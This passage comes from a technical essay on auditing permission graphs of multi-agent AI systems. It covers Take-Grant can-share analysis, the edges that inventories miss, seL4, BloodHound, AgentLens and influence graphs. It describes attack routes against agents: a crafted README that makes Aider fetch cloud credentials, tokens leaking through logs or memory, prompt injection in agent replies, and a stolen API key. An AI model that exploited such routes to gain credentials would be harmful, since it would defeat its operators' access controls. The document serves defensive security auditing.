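Ray's results cover policies without take or grant edges, so they don't show how hard can-share would be with budgets added. Software can still enforce a policy that nobody can fully analyse, because it only has to update the counters and check the next call.

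For a system with no exact test, the auditor can run can-share without the conditions and rely on a "no". If the answer is "yes", a program can apply the conditions and try every sequence of steps up to a fixed length, using a limited set of amounts and times. This search may find a witness that works in practice, but if it finds none, a longer one could still exist.

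## What a permission graph leaves out

A "no" from can-share covers only the routes that the auditor's graph can represent. A graph is complete if, whenever someone in the real system gains a right, some sequence of Take-Grant steps gives the same party the same right in the graph. A complete graph may have extra edges, which can only cause false alarms. But one missing edge can turn a "yes" into a "no", and the program's output looks the same as for a correct "no".

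### What inventories tend to miss

An auditor usually starts from an inventory of each agent's tools, credentials and files. This inventory often misses what an agent can do by running general commands, which can stand in for a tool the company has blocked. Suppose the timetable company gives the coding agent C no tool for reading the vault V, but lets C run shell commands on a machine where an engineer has already signed in to V. The inventory shows no access to the vault, but C can fetch the production key with one command, so the graph needs a take edge from C to V. In the AuthorityLens measurements, the planning mode that removed command-line access was also the one that greatly reduced what an agent could do.

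A tool with a narrow description can have broad effects too. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Aider, an open-source coding agent that can fetch web pages. An attacker can write a project's README so that a link to one of the cloud provider's internal addresses looks like a link to documentation. On many cloud machines, that address returns temporary credentials for the machine's own role. Aider asks the user to confirm the request, but neither the confirmation step nor the code that fetches the page checks where the link leads. The test confirmed that Aider sent the request, but not that it received a credential. An inventory would list this tool as reading web pages, which is an inert right. If the cloud machine does return credentials, the graph should instead give Aider t over the machine's role.

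Credentials also end up in places that aren't meant for managing access. If the deployment agent D records each failed request in full, its log may contain the production key, and an agent that reads the log to explain an outage can take the key's rights. Agent memory is harder to check, because an agent may save a summary that includes a token and load it months later while working for someone else. A credential can also be exposed without being saved. Lv and colleagues found, for example, that the coding agent Roo-Code received an authorization code over an unencrypted connection during sign-in, so someone watching the connection could have read it.

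An inventory usually lists the people who approve requests only as conditions on an agent's permissions, if it lists them at all. But these people have rights of their own, often more than any agent. Suppose an engineer, E, reviews agent C's work and also administers the production database, P. C reports that an update has failed and asks for a temporary password, and E pastes one into the chat. E has now passed C a right to access P, although C's settings give it none.

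The auditor would cover this by drawing E as a subject with all of E's rights, plus the grant right (g) over C. Can-share would then be true for almost everything E can do, so an auditor who trusts E not to share passwords may prefer to omit the grant edge and record that assumption.

The last common gap is tools added after the audit. Suppose an engineer later gives the reporting agent R a search tool whose server runs under the same account as D. The server can use whatever D's account can use, and it may be able to pass credentials to R. The create rule doesn't cover this server, because it starts with rights that no subject in the graph gave it. The auditor has to redraw the graph whenever someone adds a tool or a credential.

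### Software flaws as missing edges

An undiscovered software flaw creates an edge that no inventory lists. *Zero Trust for AI Agents Starts With Fixing Zero Visibility* (The Hacker News, 2026) recounts a case described by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which an attacker bypassed the authentication on an agent application, obtained an API key and used $600,000 worth of model access in three weeks. Anyone who knew of the flaw effectively held t over the place where the key was stored. An auditor who checked the settings beforehand would have assumed that the login step kept strangers out.

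A carefully designed network can still contain such edges. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, two OpenAI models compromised a hardened test network that had no deliberately planted way in. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

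The auditor can work out where an unknown flaw would matter by adding each missing take or grant edge on its own and rerunning the test. The repaired timetable graph has seven vertices: T (the triage agent), C, D, R, V, P and F (the configuration folder). They allow 84 take and grant edges, three of which already exist. Of the other 81, 22 let T gain write access to P, and all 22 join T or C to D, V or F.

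| Missing edge between | How many change the answer to "yes" | Something that could cause one |
|---|---|---|
| T or C and D | 8 of 8 | A flaw lets C edit D's settings |
| T or C and V | 8 of 8 | C has a working password for the vault |
| T or C and F | 6 of 8 | F contains a token for adding tool connections to C |

The two harmless edges are take edges from T to F and from C to F, which only create false bridges. The last example in the table is easy to overlook because nobody gives T or C a new permission. D can load the token from F, fetch the production key from V and add the key to C's configuration. C can then pass the key to T through a new drop box.

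This exercise shows the engineers which boundaries need the most testing. However, it assumes that only one edge is missing, and the number of candidate edges grows with the square of the number of vertices, so a graph with 1,000 vertices has nearly two million. For a graph that large, it would be quicker to search once from each end and then look for gaps that a single edge would close.

### Earlier graphs of real systems

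Bishop's doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems: Do They Exist?*, concludes that they do, "with the proper extensions", and proposes three. So an auditor can draw every permission correctly and still miss a route if the four basic rules don't describe what the system lets people do with those permissions.

The most complete Take-Grant graph of a real system is probably the one for seL4. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use what. In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone adapted Take-Grant to seL4 and produced what they believed was the first machine-checked proof about a Take-Grant model.

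The graph is complete largely because of the kernel's design. A program has no authority beyond the capabilities it holds, and the kernel keeps those in tables that programs can't alter directly. Even unused memory has a capability. The kernel's tables therefore contain every edge, so an auditor doesn't need a separate inventory.

The rules differ slightly from the classical ones. There is no take rule, so all transfers are grants, and a program needs an explicit right to create anything because new objects use up memory. Elkaduwe and colleagues group everything joined by grant edges, in either direction, into subsystems, which are much like islands. Their main theorem is that no sequence of operations, however many new entities it creates, can give a subsystem more authority over an existing entity than its members already hold between them.

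The computer-checked proof had to state assumptions that the pen-and-paper proofs had left implicit. One is that no capability may refer to something that doesn't exist yet. Otherwise, a program could create a new object in that place, and the old capability would give access to it. Agent systems can easily break this assumption. If a token still covers a deleted folder called "releases", it may start working again when someone creates a new folder with the same name. To account for this, the auditor would have to draw an edge to the new folder before the folder exists.

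When an seL4 system starts, a resource manager creates the programs and at first holds grant rights over all of them, which puts everything in one subsystem. The programs become isolated only after the manager gives up those rights and exits. In many agent systems, an orchestrator agent starts the others, assigns their tasks, and normally keeps running. If it also keeps its grant edges, all its agents remain in one island.

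A graph that is complete for the model may not cover everything the kernel can do. Ruling out such gaps requires a proof that every kernel operation corresponds to one or more steps in the model, and Elkaduwe and colleagues only sketched that proof. Data61, the Australian research organization that published a later version of the model, states that this version isn't connected with the seL4 code and doesn't completely describe the kernel's behaviour. *seL4 enforces integrity* presents a separate machine-checked proof that does apply to the kernel's C code and puts an upper limit on how authority can change.

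The proofs have to change with the system. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the seL4 proofs had stayed current through almost a decade of changes to the requirements, design and code. But an agent's tool list can change several times in a week.

Running AI agents on seL4 wouldn't by itself make their permission graph complete. In the model, reading and writing never change who holds which capability. If an agent wrote a bearer token into a message, the kernel's tables would still record only permission to write.

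Companies already use graphs to look for dangerous permission paths in ordinary networks. BloodHound, a well-known tool from the security firm SpecterOps, does this for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's users, groups and computers. BloodHound's edges mostly show how someone who controls one account or machine could gain control of another. Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026) reports that the commercial version now also covers AWS (Amazon's cloud service) and Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own identities.

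BloodHound gets its data from collectors, programs that read permissions from live systems. This avoids errors from outdated documents, but a collector can report only what it has permission to read. Security Boulevard's *Defining the Undefined* points out that the paths a user can see depend on the scope of collection.

NetSPI's *ADPathFinder* gives an example from a training network. The account J.REPORTER can log in to a database server and act there as a second account. That server has an administrator's link to another database server, where commands can be run on the underlying machine. That machine has powerful rights over the software that manages the network's other computers. A separate collector supplied the last edge, so a graph of Active Directory alone would have missed the route.

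Other extensions add people. ManagerOfHound, by the security researcher Christensen, looks for ways to gain privileges through the relationship between managers and their subordinates.

Collected graphs can still reveal a lot that companies didn't know. *What AWS Beta Customers Found* (Heinsen, 2026), a post on SpecterOps' site, reports that customers who tried the AWS version before its release found unexpected paths to sensitive access. SpecterOps has a product to sell, but the finding is plausible because few people can trace several steps of cloud permissions by hand.

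### The nearest tools for AI agents

Two projects from 2026 search graphs of agent systems for dangerous paths. Their edges don't mean the same thing as take and grant edges.

| Method | What an edge means | What it has been tried on |
|---|---|---|
| Can-share | One party can take another's rights or grant rights to it | No published agent deployment |
| AgentLens, by Lv and colleagues | One part of an agent's program calls another, passes data to it or controls whether it runs | Five coding agents, plus 20 known flaws in a sixth agent |
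| The influence graph in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* | One agent could influence another strongly enough to matter | One invented company with ten agents |

AgentLens builds its graph from an agent's source code and settings. Each vertex is a part of the program, such as a tool, a memory store or the interface to the language model. AgentLens uses public vulnerability databases and its own scan of the code to mark the parts that may have weaknesses, and it records defences such as permission checks. It then looks for paths from inputs an attacker could control to critical operations, such as running code or opening files.

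For each path found, a language model writes a test input and places it within a realistic task of up to five turns. AgentLens then runs the agent with its normal defences and checks whether the agent does something it shouldn't.

AgentLens found 70 paths and 44 confirmed vulnerabilities across Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code, taking about 40 minutes per agent on average. In OpenClaw, another open-source agent, it found 15 of 20 known flaws with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the language model it used, found at most two of them alone. The graph therefore seems to help considerably, but AgentLens still missed a quarter of the known flaws. Lv and colleagues can't say how many flaws remain undetected in the five main agents.

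A "yes" from AgentLens is stronger than one from can-share because the agent performed the action. A "no" is much weaker because it could mean either that the other paths are blocked or that the test inputs failed. AgentLens also examines one agent's program at a time, whereas can-share follows rights through any number of agents and any sequence of steps.

An auditor can combine can-share analysis with reports of software flaws. For example, Lv and colleagues found that Roo-Code could apply changes to files outside its workspace, the folder it was supposed to stay in. An auditor who relied on the documentation would have drawn edges only to files in the workspace. After learning of the flaw, the auditor can add edges to every script and settings file that Roo-Code can reach, then run can-share on the whole company's permission graph.

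Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes an influence graph whose vertices are agents. An edge from agent U to agent V has two requirements. The first is that U can write something V can read, or that the two can communicate directly. Direct communication counts in both directions, because even a reply to a task could contain a prompt injection.

Second, U's potential influence on V must reach a threshold that the company chooses. To calculate this influence, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments. The distance between two different resources is F × 2^−(2D + 1), where D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. When the agents are connected through a shared resource, the potential influence is the greatest distance between any resource U can write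 and any V can read. When they communicate directly, it is the greatest distance between any resource U can use and any V can use.

In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering belong to the same division, at depth 1. Two highly sensitive resources, one in each department, have a distance of 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, which is also the threshold. One agent writes release decisions to a queue that another agent reads, but everything involved is in the same part of Finance. The potential influence is only about 0.014, so the graph has no edge for this channel even though the channel exists.

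The threshold helps a company focus on influence that crosses important boundaries, but it makes the graph incomplete by design. An auditor who wanted to rely on the absence of a path would have to set the threshold to zero.

The method does flag cases where an agent can influence whoever approves its requests. In the example, an agent requesting a release writes evidence that the approving agent reads. Both agents have fairly narrow permissions, so reviewing each one separately would probably reveal nothing wrong.

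This graph is closer to can-know than to can-share because its edges represent influence rather than rights. In the repaired timetable company, with the threshold at zero, it would contain the same path from T through C to D as the can-know analysis. The method would then count D's permissions as part of T's effective authority, even though can-share is false for T.

Parisel's graph also has a fixed set of agents and permissions, so it doesn't represent an agent that starts another or a credential that moves. If T obtained the production key, the company would have to add that permission and recalculate the graph, whereas can-share is designed to find such changes before they happen. Both methods depend on accurate information about the company, and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* leaves open how to collect that information and keep it current.
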